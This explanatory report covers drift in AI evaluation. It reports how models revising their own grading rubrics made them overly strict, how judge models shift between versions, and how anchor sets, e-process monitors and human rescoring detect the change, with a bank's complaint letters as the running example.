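### Asking a model to improve the rubric

Organisations often ask a language model to review a rubric for ambiguities and gaps, which takes little effort and seems careful. Asgari and colleagues ran four rounds of this kind of review and tested the results on 36 correct and 72 flawed reports about the same cloud environments.

Starting from the handwritten rubric, two runs with Opus cut the share of correct reports that passed from 97% to 6% in one run and 11% in the other. Haiku also cut it to 6%, and Sonnet cut it to 64%. In the payroll example, Opus's final rubric required a report to recommend making the files private, to note that logging was also off on a second account, and to mention at least one minor weakness. None of the three correct reports did any of these things, so all three failed. Across the 12 environments, the number of checks requiring advice on fixing a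 problem rose from 1 to 13 in that run.

The team also started from a rubric that Opus had improved using labelled examples. Opus's first draft passed only 5.6% of correct reports. The team then showed Opus 36 reports marked pass or fail, and a single revision raised the figure to about 83%. The revision added an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory. This question caught all 12 reports that omitted a problem nobody had planned for when writing the rubric, such as storage keys unchanged for 400 days.

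After four rounds of review, the rubric caught only 25% of these omissions in one Opus run and 8% in the other. Opus had deleted the open question in nearly every environment, calling it "vague" in one note. In the payroll environment, it objected that the question's example hinted at weaknesses that didn't exist. The example described the kind of weakness the test reports had left out, but Opus had never seen the inventory that contained it. Sonnet replaced the question with a list of the items it expected, and the catch rate also fell to 25%. Haiku wrote the expected answer into some of the checks, and the rate fell to 67%.

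On a dashboard, a fall in the pass rate from 97% to 6% would be hard to miss, though staff might blame the system and rewrite its prompt until every report contained the advice the new checks required. The loss of the open question would be much harder to notice. Suppose that 90% of a system's reports are correct, 8% have flaws of the planted kinds and 2% omit something unforeseen. With the rates from the second Opus run, the overall pass rate would go from 75.0% to 74.4%, but 11 in 12 of the reports with unforeseen omissions would now pass, where none had before. The rubric would still catch every planted flaw it caught at the start, so a test set made only of those flaws would not reveal the change either.

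Tests written by a model were no better at finding an overly strict rubric. The team asked the model to write test reports with intended verdicts, had a judge grade them, and let the model revise the rubric wherever the judge's verdict differed from the intended one. The verdicts matched on 71 or 72 of the 72 reports in every round, but the rubric still passed only 5.6% of the correct reports. The model's own examples of good reports included advice on fixing problems, so its tests contained the same mistake as its rubric.

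Self-review also undid improvements that human labels had brought to the rubrics for the public datasets. Using 48 labelled responses from RAGTruth, Opus raised the pass rate for faithful responses from 42.9% to 71.4%. One round of self-review then cut it to 46.4%, partly because Opus restored a strict check on minor details that the annotators had been willing to overlook. On SummEdits, one round cut the pass rate for consistent summaries from 78.4% to 54.9%.

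Keeping the number of checks fixed did not prevent the drift. Restricting the model to deleting or merging checks worked much better. The rates hardly changed on the cloud reports or RAGTruth. On SummEdits, the share of consistent summaries that passed fell to 70.6%, but that drop could be due to chance.

The rubric writers, revisers and judges were all Claude models, and models from other companies might add different requirements or be less likely to add any. The samples were also small, with only 12 unforeseen omissions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the drops from 97% to 6% and from 100% to 8% are far too large to be noise.

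### Credit and blame for each check

Before deleting a check, the bank would want to know what it contributes. Counting the replies that the check fails is a poor measure, because other checks may fail the same replies. Asgari and colleagues instead use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a shared result among those who produced it.

One way to divide responsibility for a failed output among a rubric's checks is to add the checks one at a time in random order and assign responsibility to the first one that fails the output. If three checks fail the same output, each is the first of the three in a third of the possible orders, so each receives a third of the responsibility. The calculation is this simple only when an output must pass every check. A check's share counts as credit if the output is flawed and as blame if it is correct.

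The team illustrates this with four checks, A to D, and five outputs.

| Output | Label | Checks that failed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flawed | A | A gets 1 credit |
| 2 | Flawed | A, B | A and B get ½ credit each |
| 3 | Flawed | B, C, D | B, C and D get ⅓ credit each |
| 4 | Correct | D | D gets 1 blame |
| 5 | Correct | None | None |

Check A has 1.5 credits, B has 0.83, and C and D have 0.33 each. The credits add up to 3, the number of flawed outputs caught, and the blame adds up to 1, the number of correct outputs that failed. A also has a unique catch, since only A fails output 1, and deleting A would let that flawed output pass. Deleting D would let correct output 4 pass and lose no catches, since B and C still fail output 3. Deleting B alone or C alone would change no verdict. But deleting B, C and D together would let flawed output 3 pass, so the bank should recalculate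 after every deletion.

In the cloud reports, the models deleted 186 checks during self-review, across 12 series of revisions. By this method, 78 of those checks had a unique catch and only 2 carried any blame. When Opus reviewed the handwritten rubric, the final version failed 34 correct reports, all because of checks Opus had added or rewritten.

The figures are only as reliable as the labelled examples they are based on. A check for a rare flaw gets no credit if no labelled output has that flaw. At the bank, a check that replies handle a customer's bereavement properly might get no credit for a year and still be essential. The strongest safeguard that Asgari and colleagues tested therefore also protects checks that came from people or labels, whatever their score.

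### If the standard is open to interpretation

Asgari and colleagues knew which cloud reports were correct because they had planted the flaws. Nobody can fix the meaning of "fair, clear and not misleading" in advance, so two complaint handlers can read the same letter and reach opposite conclusions. If both are reasonable, it is hard to say that a rubric which fails the letter has departed from the standard.

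Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, revisits a well-known version of this dispute, a 1958 debate between the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller about an imaginary rule banning vehicles from a park. Hart argued that rules have a core of clear applications and a "penumbra" of uncertain ones. Fuller replied that the language of a rule can never determine an outcome by itself.

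If Hart is right, rubric drift is well defined in a rule's core cases. A final reply that never says whether the bank upholds the complaint breaches the rule on any sensible reading, so a rubric that begins to pass such replies has drifted. On Fuller's view, the concept is harder to apply, because someone has to supply the rule's purpose before anyone can say what the rule requires. A rubric can still drift, however, by departing from that purpose.

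Experiments with language models suggest that the penumbra can be large. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three models the full text of OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave and asked whether particular responses complied. Each pair of models agreed about 70% of the time. Agreement among all three was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Many disagreements came from different readings of the same principle. However, the test questions were designed to force a choice between competing values, so agreement on everyday questions would probably be higher.

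*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested 56 rules adapted from the principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude. For 20 of them, at least one of five judge models disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations. Few financial regulations are that vague, although those that rely on the word "fair" come close.

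He and colleagues also tried telling the judges how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges had no such guidance. So some of the disagreement comes from missing instructions rather than from a standard that has no clear meaning. But guidance can also lead judges to agree on the wrong answer. Five judges told to read "misleading" narrowly might all pass a letter that an ombudsman would condemn.

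### If changing the criteria is a way of learning

The second objection is that people often can't write good criteria until they have seen some outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this with EvalGen. The tool suggests criteria for judging a model's outputs, has the user grade some of those outputs, and picks the automatic checks that best match the grades. Nine experienced developers used it to evaluate a model that extracted the names of well-known people and organisations from tweets.

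As they graded, the developers added criteria for kinds of failure they hadn't expected and reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them began by failing any output in which an extracted item was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most items were proper nouns. Another began to wonder whether the model should be allowed to extract "Nike" from the hashtag "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

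Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. They doubt that more time would have ended it, because people's criteria depended on the particular outputs they saw. They compare it to teachers revising a marking scheme as they find common errors, and to courts, whose criteria never completely settle because new cases keep arriving. They also question whether there is a "ground truth" for graders to discover.

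The study was small, each developer had at most 40 minutes with the tool, and none used it on a deployed system. Still, the observation is plausible, and it is a reason not to freeze a rubric on the day of approval. A bank that froze its rubric then would have no way to deal with a failure that first appeared in the fourth month.

The developers, however, were free to decide what they wanted from the tool, whereas the bank has a rule to meet and can compare each change with it. Suppose graders notice that some drafts offer a refund of "up to £40" when the customer will receive £12. Adding a check against this brings the rubric closer to a rule that forbids misleading replies. The graders also notice that a third of drafts leave out the amount, and they relax the check for this because failing so many seems harsh. This moves the rubric away from a rule that requires the amount. Both changes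 came from looking at outputs, but only the second is rubric drift.

Relaxing a criterion from "all" to "most" corrects a mistake if the original criterion was stricter than the standard. If the standard does say "all", the developers have adjusted the criterion to suit the model. The outputs alone aren't enough to determine which happened.

### Decided cases and expert verdicts

The bank needs an outside source to settle whether its rubric matches the rule. This could be decided cases, such as the ombudsman's published decisions, or verdicts from qualified people who judge replies against the rule without consulting the rubric. Both apply the rule's general wording to particular cases, which gives the bank answers to compare with its rubric's results.

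The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that a precedent partly constitutes the law, as well as providing evidence of what the law is. After a court ruling, a question that reasonable people could have answered either way may have only one correct answer. Ombudsman decisions carry less weight, since the FCA treats them as a factor for firms to consider, but they still narrow the range of defensible readings.

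There is some evidence that past decisions guide judgement better than written rules do. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested this with three Reddit communities that decide which comments to remove and two demographic groups that rated how toxic posts were. People and language models judged new items using either written guidelines or similar past decisions. Past decisions improved accuracy in four of the five groups, by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 for models. The improvement was significant only when the past decisions determined the outcome, not when people could consult them and decide for themselves. Matching a community's taste in comments is different from meeting a legal duty, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a bank. The experiments with labelled reports and responses also support using past decisions, since a few dozen verdicts corrected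 rubrics that repeated self-review could not.

Cases have to be interpreted too, because no two are identical and someone must decide which differences matter. The encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The court held the manufacturer liable, but the facts alone don't show whether the ruling covers only drinks, anything people consume or any product that could cause injury. Similarly, a decision that a letter about overdraft fees should have shown its calculation might cover only overdraft fees, all fees or every refund.

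Several rules may also fit all the existing cases equally well. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, notes that judges then choose between them on grounds such as justice or policy. Two rubrics could agree on every decided complaint but disagree on a new letter, and neither has drifted until someone decides a case like it. Past decisions can also be wrong. In common-law systems, lower courts generally have to follow a higher court's mistaken ruling until a court with the power to overrule it does so, and the new ruling then normally applies retroactively. A rubric that followed the old ruling would turn out to have been wrong from the start.

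The ombudsman's cases are also unrepresentative, because they come only from customers who took a dispute that far. A letter so confusing that the customer gives up never becomes a case. Expert verdicts on randomly chosen replies can fill that gap, but disagreement between experts limits how small a drift the bank can detect. If two handlers give different verdicts on 8% of replies, a rubric that differs from one of them on 8% may agree with the other. Such disagreement could not explain a fall from 97% to 6% on the same reports with the same labels.

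Expert handlers who have worked with the rubric for a year may also label replies by its checks without noticing. Habit alone can influence a grade. For example, one developer who used EvalGen marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades. The bank can reduce this risk by having a qualified person who has never seen the rubric do some of the labelling, using only the rule and the ombudsman's decisions.

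## Judge drift: when the model that scores changes

A bank's scores can shift even if it keeps its rubric in line with decided cases, because the language model that applies the rubric, the judge, can change. Judge drift is a change in how the judge scores the same output under the same rubric. Human raters also drift, but an organisation rarely replaces all of them at once.

### How a judge changes

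The most obvious cause of judge drift is a new version of the model. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The study compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average score changed in every pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 45 points higher than Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 4.6 averaged 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite averaged 125 points higher than its predecessor.

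These results contradict a common belief that newer judges are harsher. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested that belief on machine learning research proposals, using models whose weights they had downloaded and frozen. They also measured how much of the top 30% of proposals changed when the new version did the scoring. Even the same version picks a somewhat different top 30% on a second pass, so the last column gives only the change beyond that noise.

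| Newer judge | Effect on scores | Change in top 30% | Beyond noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 | The average rises by a third of a standard deviation | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 4 | Scores fall for weak proposals and rise for strong ones | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 93% of proposals get the same score | 59% | 14 points |

Each of these changes needs a different response. Recalibrating, or adjusting the new scores to match the old scale, can correct a shift in the average. When the order of items changes, no adjustment to the old scores can recover the new order, so someone has to score the items again. A judge that gives almost everything the same score is useless for that task. The new Mistral model still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, so its comments would have given little reason for suspicion.

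An organisation can also cause judge drift by editing the instructions around the rubric. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, told a judge to keep the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower score when undecided between two. The model and the list of qualities stayed the same, but the average helpfulness score fell by 0.15 on a 0-to-1 scale.

Software that reads the judge's answers can have a similar effect. In one experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), a program compared pairs of responses and recorded a win for the first response whenever it could not read the judge's opening verdict. The logs didn't show how often this happened. If a new model formats its answers differently, such a rule can change the reported score even when the verdicts are the same.

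### Why the score alone is ambiguous

Suppose that 96% of the bank's replies meet the standard in March, and the judge passes 99% of the good replies and 25% of the flawed ones. The reported score is 0.96 × 99 + 0.04 × 25 = 96%. In November the score is 90%. At least two explanations fit:

- The system has got worse. Only 88% of replies are good, and the judge is the same as before: 0.88 × 99 + 0.12 × 25 = 90%.
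- The judge has become harsher. The replies are as good as ever, but the judge passes only 93% of the good ones: 0.96 × 93 + 0.04 × 25 = 90%.

If the bank wrongly blames the system, it may undo a useful update, and if it blames the judge for a real decline, customers will keep receiving bad letters.

A more lenient judge can completely hide a decline in reply quality. Suppose the share of good replies falls to 90%, while an updated judge passes 70% of flawed replies instead of 25%. The score is 0.90 × 99% + 0.10 × 70% ≈ 96%, the same as in March. But at 20,000 replies a week, the number of flawed replies has risen from 800 to 2,000.

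Yang and colleagues call this problem "evaluator-replacement ambiguity". It would matter less if the newer judge were reliably more accurate, because the bank could then trust the new score. But in 18 comparisons between neighbouring models in two families, they found only two clear gains in accuracy, both from replacing the smallest Qwen3 model (1.7 billion parameters) with the next size up.

Asking the same judge several times doesn't help much, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. On a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with a majority of five.

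### Human-labelled anchors

To tell the two explanations apart, the bank needs outputs that the system can't affect. It can use an anchor set, a fixed set of outputs with fixed human labels, and have the judge rescore those outputs at intervals. Li builds a monitor based on an anchor set.

1. A cheap judge scores every item that the system produces.
2. A stronger, more expensive judge scores a random sample, 30% of items in the main version.
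3. At every fifth item, the strong judge also scores one anchor, drawn at random from a set of 200.
4. One statistical test looks for a fall in the quality of the system's output, and another looks for a change in how the strong judge scores the anchors.
5. A rule combines the two tests into a verdict of none, system or judge.

Li uses the cheap judge to save money and the strong judge to correct its scores. If the cheap judge's average is 0.90, and the strong judge scores 0.06 lower on average on the items both have scored, the corrected estimate is 0.84. Li runs this calculation separately for each combination of topic and quality, such as the helpfulness of answers to creative requests. When Li confined a moderate decline to that combination, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, while separate monitors caught it in about 70% of runs.

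For the anchors, Li calculates a gap statistic:

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

Here y is the current judge's score for the anchor and h is the anchor's human label, both between 0 and 1. If they agree, g is 0.5. If people gave a letter 0.75 and the judge gives it 0.50, g is 0.375. Before monitoring starts, the strong judge scores all 200 anchors, and the average of g becomes the baseline. Only a departure from this baseline counts as evidence of drift, so a judge that has always been a little harsher than people causes no alarm.

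The value of g depends on the anchor's text, its human label and the current judge. The text and label are fixed, and new outputs from the system under test never enter the formula, however much better or worse they get. A lasting change in the average gap must therefore come from the judge. The "judge" here includes its prompt and the software around it, so an edited rubric would also change the anchors' scores, and the bank would need a record of its own edits to rule that out.

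### Betting against an unchanged judge

The gap varies from one anchor to the next even when nothing has changed, so Li needs a test that separates a real change from luck. The test works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets, before each anchor score arrives, that the judge has become harsher. If the gap is below the baseline, the stake grows. If the gap is above it, the stake shrinks. Each result multiplies the stake by

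1 + λ × (baseline − g)

where λ is the size of the bet. The gambler can choose λ using earlier anchors but not the one about to arrive. A second gambler bets in the same way that the judge has become more lenient.

If the judge hasn't changed, the gap equals the baseline on average, so the game is fair and the expected stake stays at £1. The chance of ever turning £1 into £100 in a fair game is at most 1 in 100, however long the game lasts (Ville's inequality). If more than 1% of gamblers reached £100 and stopped there, gamblers would hold more than £1 each on average, which a fair game doesn't allow.

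If the judge has become harsher, the stake grows quickly. If the baseline is 0.5 and the judge now scores every anchor 0.25 too low, g is 0.375. With the largest bet allowed here, λ = 2, each anchor multiplies the stake by 1.25, and the stake passes £100 after 21 anchors. At one anchor every five items, that takes 105 items. When Li artificially lowered scores by 0.25 and added noise, the median delay was 120 items on one dataset and 140 on the other.

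The running value of such a stake is called an e-process, and a large value is evidence that the judge has changed. Li runs ten e-processes, one for each of two directions in each of the five qualities scored, and raises the alarm when any reaches 100. This limits the chance of a false alarm from the anchors to at most 10% for as long as the monitor runs, even if staff check it after every item.

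### The guard window

A harsher judge also lowers the scores of ordinary items, so the test on the system may raise an alarm before the test on the anchors does. Li's rule therefore waits for a number of items, called the guard window, before attributing the alarm to the system.

| Alarms | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither test raises one | None |
| The anchor alarm comes first, alone, or within the guard window after the system alarm | Judge |
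| The system alarm comes alone, or the anchor alarm comes after the guard window has ended | System |

A wider window allows more time for an anchor alarm, but it delays the verdict when the system is at fault. It cannot raise the rate of false "judge" verdicts above 10%, because the limit on false anchor alarms holds at any point in time.

If the system and the judge both get worse, the intended verdict is "judge". Li reasons that a changed judge makes the system alarm untrustworthy. A verdict of "judge" therefore doesn't rule out a problem with the system, and the bank would still have to check the quality of the system's replies.

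### Results on two datasets

Li tested the method on HelpSteer2, a collection of assistants' answers that people rated on five qualities, and on TL;DR, a collection of summaries that people rated on four. Each run was a stream of 1,200 items, with the change at item 300. Li repeated each experiment 60 times with different random draws.

In the version change, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong judge. The new model was slightly more lenient on most qualities, with average scores changing by −0.01 to +0.07. Detecting a change this small required many anchor scores.

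| Anchors | HelpSteer2: detected | Median delay | TL;DR: detected | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, one every 20th item | 4 of 60 (7%) | 660 items | 4 of 60 (7%) | 810 items |
| 150, one every 8th item | 37 of 60 (62%) | 652 items | 23 of 60 (38%) | 516 items |
| 200, one every 5th item | 60 of 60 (100%) | 498 items | 50 of 60 (83%) | 555 items |

After the change, the sparse schedule produced only 45 anchor scores, compared with 180 for the dense one. The monitor did not attribute the drift to the system in any of these runs, partly because the system test detects only falls in scores, and a more lenient judge tends to raise them.

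The stricter prompt was a harder test because it lowered most scores and could trigger a false system alarm. In half of the 120 runs only the judge changed, and in the other half the system got worse too. On HelpSteer2, the verdict was "judge" in 91 of 120 runs with a guard window of 50 items, 102 with a window of 150, and 110 with a window of 300. On TL;DR, where the prompt lowered scores further, the counts for the same windows were 115, 119 and 120. The median delay before the anchor alarm was 370 items on HelpSteer2 and 205 on TL;DR.

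With too few anchors, a monitor can mistake a change in the judge for a change in the system, which can be worse than missing the change. In a test using the artificial drop in scores, Li tried 50 anchors scored every 20th item, with a short guard window. When only the judge had changed, the monitor made this mistake in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR. A bank that wants a sensitive test of its system therefore needs a correspondingly fast test of its judge.

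When only the system got worse, the monitor correctly attributed the decline to the system in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. It wrongly reported judge drift twice on each dataset in these runs, and twice on each when nothing had changed, which is within the 10% limit.

These figures come from simulations that drew repeatedly on stored scores, so "60 of 60" means the method reliably caught this one version change, not that it would catch 60 different ones. The close match between theory and results is reassuring, but all the judges were Gemini models, and detection rates for another provider's judge could be quite different.

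The main version of the monitor cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item, or up to 73% with the widest guard window. At Li's prices, a strong score for a short text costs about $0.0016, so the bank would pay roughly $20 a week for 20,000 replies instead of $31. A cheaper version cost 21% as much as full strong scoring but missed most declines in the system. Labelling the anchors would cost more than the computing, because 200 letters at three minutes each take ten hours.

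Delay matters more to the bank than cost. A delay of 498 items would last about four hours if the bank monitored all 20,000 weekly replies, but nearly nine days if it monitored only its weekly sample of 400.

### Testing again after every observation

Li describes a simpler method as the industry's default. Staff average the most recent gaps between judge and human labels, compare the result with the baseline using a z-test, and raise an alarm if a difference that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. They repeat the test whenever a new score arrives.

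The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test at a time fixed in advance. Each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would pass 50% by the 14th test. Successive tests on a moving window share most of their data, so the chance grows more slowly, but it still grows. In Li's streams of 240 anchor scores each, the repeated z-test raised a false alarm in 75% of unchanged streams on HelpSteer2 and 67% on TL;DR.

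Li also tried the Page–Hinkley test, an older method for detecting change. It adds up how far each result departs from the baseline, less a small allowance, and raises an alarm when the total rises more than a set amount above its lowest point. Li set that amount using 60 extra streams with no change. The first figure in each cell of this table is for HelpSteer2 and the second is for TL;DR.

| Method | False alarms when nothing changed | Version change detected | Stricter prompt detected |
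|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |
| Repeated z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |

The detection rates appear to leave out alarms that came before the change, which would explain why the e-process scores 97% here and 60 of 60 earlier. The z-test's fast alarms are weak evidence of a change because it also fires on most unchanged streams. Page–Hinkley kept false alarms down but mostly missed the subtle version change.

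The comparison covers only one stream length. Li's gamblers set their bets using all past gaps, so after a year without a change they would probably adapt more slowly than they did after 300 items.

A bank that doesn't need a continuous monitor can use a paired t-test, which is simpler. Sunkavalli had old and new versions of the judge score the same essays, then used the test to compare each essay's new score with its old one. For four of the five version changes, 20 essays gave the test at least an 86% chance of detecting the change. The smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, needed about 100 essays.

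Pairing is efficient because it removes differences between essays. Li compares each anchor with the average gap for the whole set, so those differences remain as noise. However, the paired test is valid for a single comparison, such as a known change of version. A bank that ran it every week at the 5% level would expect two or three false alarms a year.

### Correlation with earlier scores

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* proposes measuring drift as 1 minus the correlation between new and earlier scores. This measure could also be used to test the judge, and it needs no human labels. But it misses any uniform shift in scores, which can greatly change a pass rate.

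Suppose a judge gives five letters 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and the bank passes anything that scores at least 0.6. Four letters pass. An updated judge scores every letter 0.2 lower, and only two pass. The correlation between the old and new scores is 1, so the measured drift is 0, although the pass rate has halved.

Li's data show the same problem with a real judge. Under the stricter prompt, the average helpfulness score on HelpSteer2 fell by 0.152, but the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.90, so the measured drift is only 0.10. The average verbosity score changed by only 0.025, but the correlation was 0.60, so the measured drift is 0.40. An operator who relied on this measure would have investigated verbosity first and might have ignored the much larger fall in helpfulness scores.

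Correlation with human scores has the same weakness. In Sunkavalli's study, the 12 judges' correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the most lenient judge's average was 219 points above that of the most severe. Weighted kappa, another common statistic, partly depends on the level of the scores, and it clearly moved in four of the five version changes. Sunkavalli had predicted that new versions would change severity but leave kappa about the same. Still, comparing the averages directly needed fewer essays and also gave the direction and size of the shift.

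Correlation can still detect a change in how the judge ranks outputs, which an average can miss. The bank should first score the fixed outputs twice with the same version, because random variation alone keeps the correlation below 1. The correlation is undefined if a judge gives every output the same score, as the new Mistral model nearly did, so the bank should also check how many outputs share the most common score.

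### When anchors mislead

The anchors' labels must match the current standard. Suppose 50 of the bank's 200 anchors offer a refund without showing the calculation, and complaint handlers passed them in March. When the rule changes in September, staff update the rubric, and the judge correctly starts to fail those 50 letters. The average difference between the judge and the labels moves by 0.25, and the monitor soon reports judge drift, although it is the labels that are out of date. If nobody updates the rubric or the labels, the monitor reports nothing, because the judge and the labels both still follow the old rule. Li recommends relabelling anchors periodically. The bank should also relabel them whenever the rule changes, and then calculate a new baseline.

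Anchors may also differ from current traffic. Zhang and Yang used 48 anchors, half of them chosen because they were clearly sound or clearly flawed. The new Gemma model was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on these anchors, but by only 0.11 on a broader pool of proposals, a difference that could have been chance. Anchors can understate a shift as well. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the shift towards strictness was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool. The two versions placed 12.5% of the anchors on opposite sides of the threshold, compared with 33% of the pool. If the bank's anchors are all letters from March, it will learn little from them about how a new judge treats short app messages.

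An average over the anchors can hide changes that cancel out. The new Gemma model's scores fell by 0.80 standard deviations for the weakest third of the pool and rose by 0.43 for the strongest third. If the bank's anchors had a similar mix, Li's test might not detect the change, even though the judge now scored most letters differently. A change confined to one topic would also be hard to see, because Li pools the anchors across topics. Separate averages for weak and strong letters, or for each type of complaint, would help, but each group would then need enough anchors.

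Another risk with published anchors is that a newer model may have been trained on them. Zhang and Yang found that the new Qwen model could identify 29% of the proposals and the old one 12%, and that the two versions' scores differed more on proposals that a model could identify. They call this their weakest finding because the identified proposals were also older and better. A bank can largely avoid the problem by using its own letters and keeping them private.

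### Pinning the judge's version

A bank can guard against judge drift by pinning the judge, which means naming one exact version of the model in every request instead of asking for the latest. Pinning is worth doing because it stops a provider's routine update from reaching the bank without notice. But Zhang and Yang caution that even a dated version on a provider's servers does not guarantee frozen weights, and providers eventually withdraw old versions.

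OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less, but says preview models may get as little as two weeks. It lists 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for the dated GPT-4.1 version and 14 October 2026 as the notice date, only three months earlier. On its *model deprecations* page, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. It acknowledges that retiring models forces users to migrate and deprives researchers of models they need for comparative studies. Sunkavalli, for example, lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the work and has no English results for it.

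It is easier to notice that a withdrawn model has stopped answering than that a new model is answering in its place. According to Google (2026), requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the new judge in Li's version change, now go automatically to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a similar change for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose requests have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December 2026, a month after the notice. A bank that had pinned its judge to either name could have a new judge without changing its own software. It therefore needs to keep scoring its anchors even when the version is pinned.

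During the notice period, the bank can score the same human-labelled outputs with both versions and use the difference to adjust the new scores to the old scale. In Sunkavalli's simulation, the switch from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would have made a year group's essays appear to decline by 133 points. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays reduced this false decline to about zero on average, typically within 13 points either way.

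That corrects the average but not the individual scores. For the Qwen and Gemma models, Zhang and Yang found that even the best straight-line adjustment explained less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals' scores changed. The bank could use adjusted scores to continue its weekly chart, but not to decide whether a particular letter was good enough.

A bank can avoid the forced retirement of its judge model by running an open-weight model on its own computers. The weights then stay the same, although staff can still change the prompt or the surrounding software. A frozen judge also keeps its original mistakes, and its training doesn't cover later changes to the rules. The bank will probably want a better judge eventually, and it will need human-labelled letters to compare the two.

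## Re-scoring stored outputs to find what changed

Comparing two judges on labelled letters shows how they differ, but not how much of a fall in the bank's score came from the judge. The bank can measure that by scoring its stored replies again. Testing organisations have long re-scored pupils' answers in the same way, because human raters also grow harsher or more lenient over time.

### How a national school test checks its scorers

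The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of US pupils and reports whether achievement is rising or falling. People grade the written answers. In 2022, according to the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), 128 scorers graded about 2.1 million answers in mathematics alone. If they had been slightly harsher than the scorers of 2019, pupils would have seemed to know less.

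NAEP guards against this with trend scoring, as described in NCES's *NAEP Item Scoring Process*. Current scorers grade a set of answers from an earlier year alongside the new ones. They must meet specified criteria on the old answers before scoring the new ones, and regularly after that. As with the bank's anchors, a lasting shift in the old answers' scores must come from the scoring.

NCES first checks how often current scorers give an old answer exactly the score it received before. This agreement should be within 8% of the agreement between scorers in the earlier year for questions worth two or three points, and within 10% for questions worth four to six points. If two scorers agreed on 90% of answers to a two-point question in 2019, 2022 scorers should match the 2019 scores on at least about 82%.

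Agreement doesn't show whether scorers have become harsher, so supervisors also compare averages. The formula in NCES's *t statistics* is

T = D / (s / √N)

where D is the average change in score, s is the standard deviation of the changes and N is the number of answers. If 200 old answers score 0.05 points lower on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, T is −1.8. The acceptable range is −1.5 to 1.5, so the team would stop scoring until the trainer and supervisor had agreed on a remedy, usually a discussion of sample answers or retraining. With many answers, this rule stops about 15% of teams that haven't drifted. That is a lot of false alarms, but a pause costs far less than a false national trend.

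Drift among trained scorers seems to be small. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports stable scoring in mathematics, slightly harsher scoring of short answers in English, and mixed results for essays. The combined effect on pupils' results was less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points. The company's business is scoring tests, and a pupil's result averages over many questions, which dilutes drift in any one of them.

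Language models differ from one another in their average scores much more than trained raters do. Sunkavalli found that, on four sets of US essays, two trained raters' averages differed by 0.7 to 1.0% of the score range, while the averages of 11 model judges spanned 15 to 33% of it.

### Choosing which outputs to score again

Suppose the bank wants to know whether its judge has changed since March. Only 16 of the 400 replies in its weekly sample failed, so staff re-score 200 old passes and 200 old failures to get enough of each. The pass rate in this set rises from 50% to 74%, and they conclude that the judge has become much more lenient.

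The judge hasn't changed, but like any judge, it is inconsistent on borderline letters. Suppose that on a second reading, it fails 2% of the letters it passed before and passes half of those it failed. In the ordinary sample of 400, about eight letters move each way and the pass rate stays at 96%. In the balanced set, four passes become failures and 100 failures become passes.

Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, show that the mix of answers alone can change whether a standard paired t-test finds drift. They constructed three tables in which scorers scored each kind of answer the same way in all three, and only the mix of answers differed. The test found no drift in the first table, strong drift towards leniency in the second (t = 6.8) and strong drift towards severity in the third (t = −4.7). They note that the same problem arises when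 an organisation compares an automated scoring engine with a revised version.

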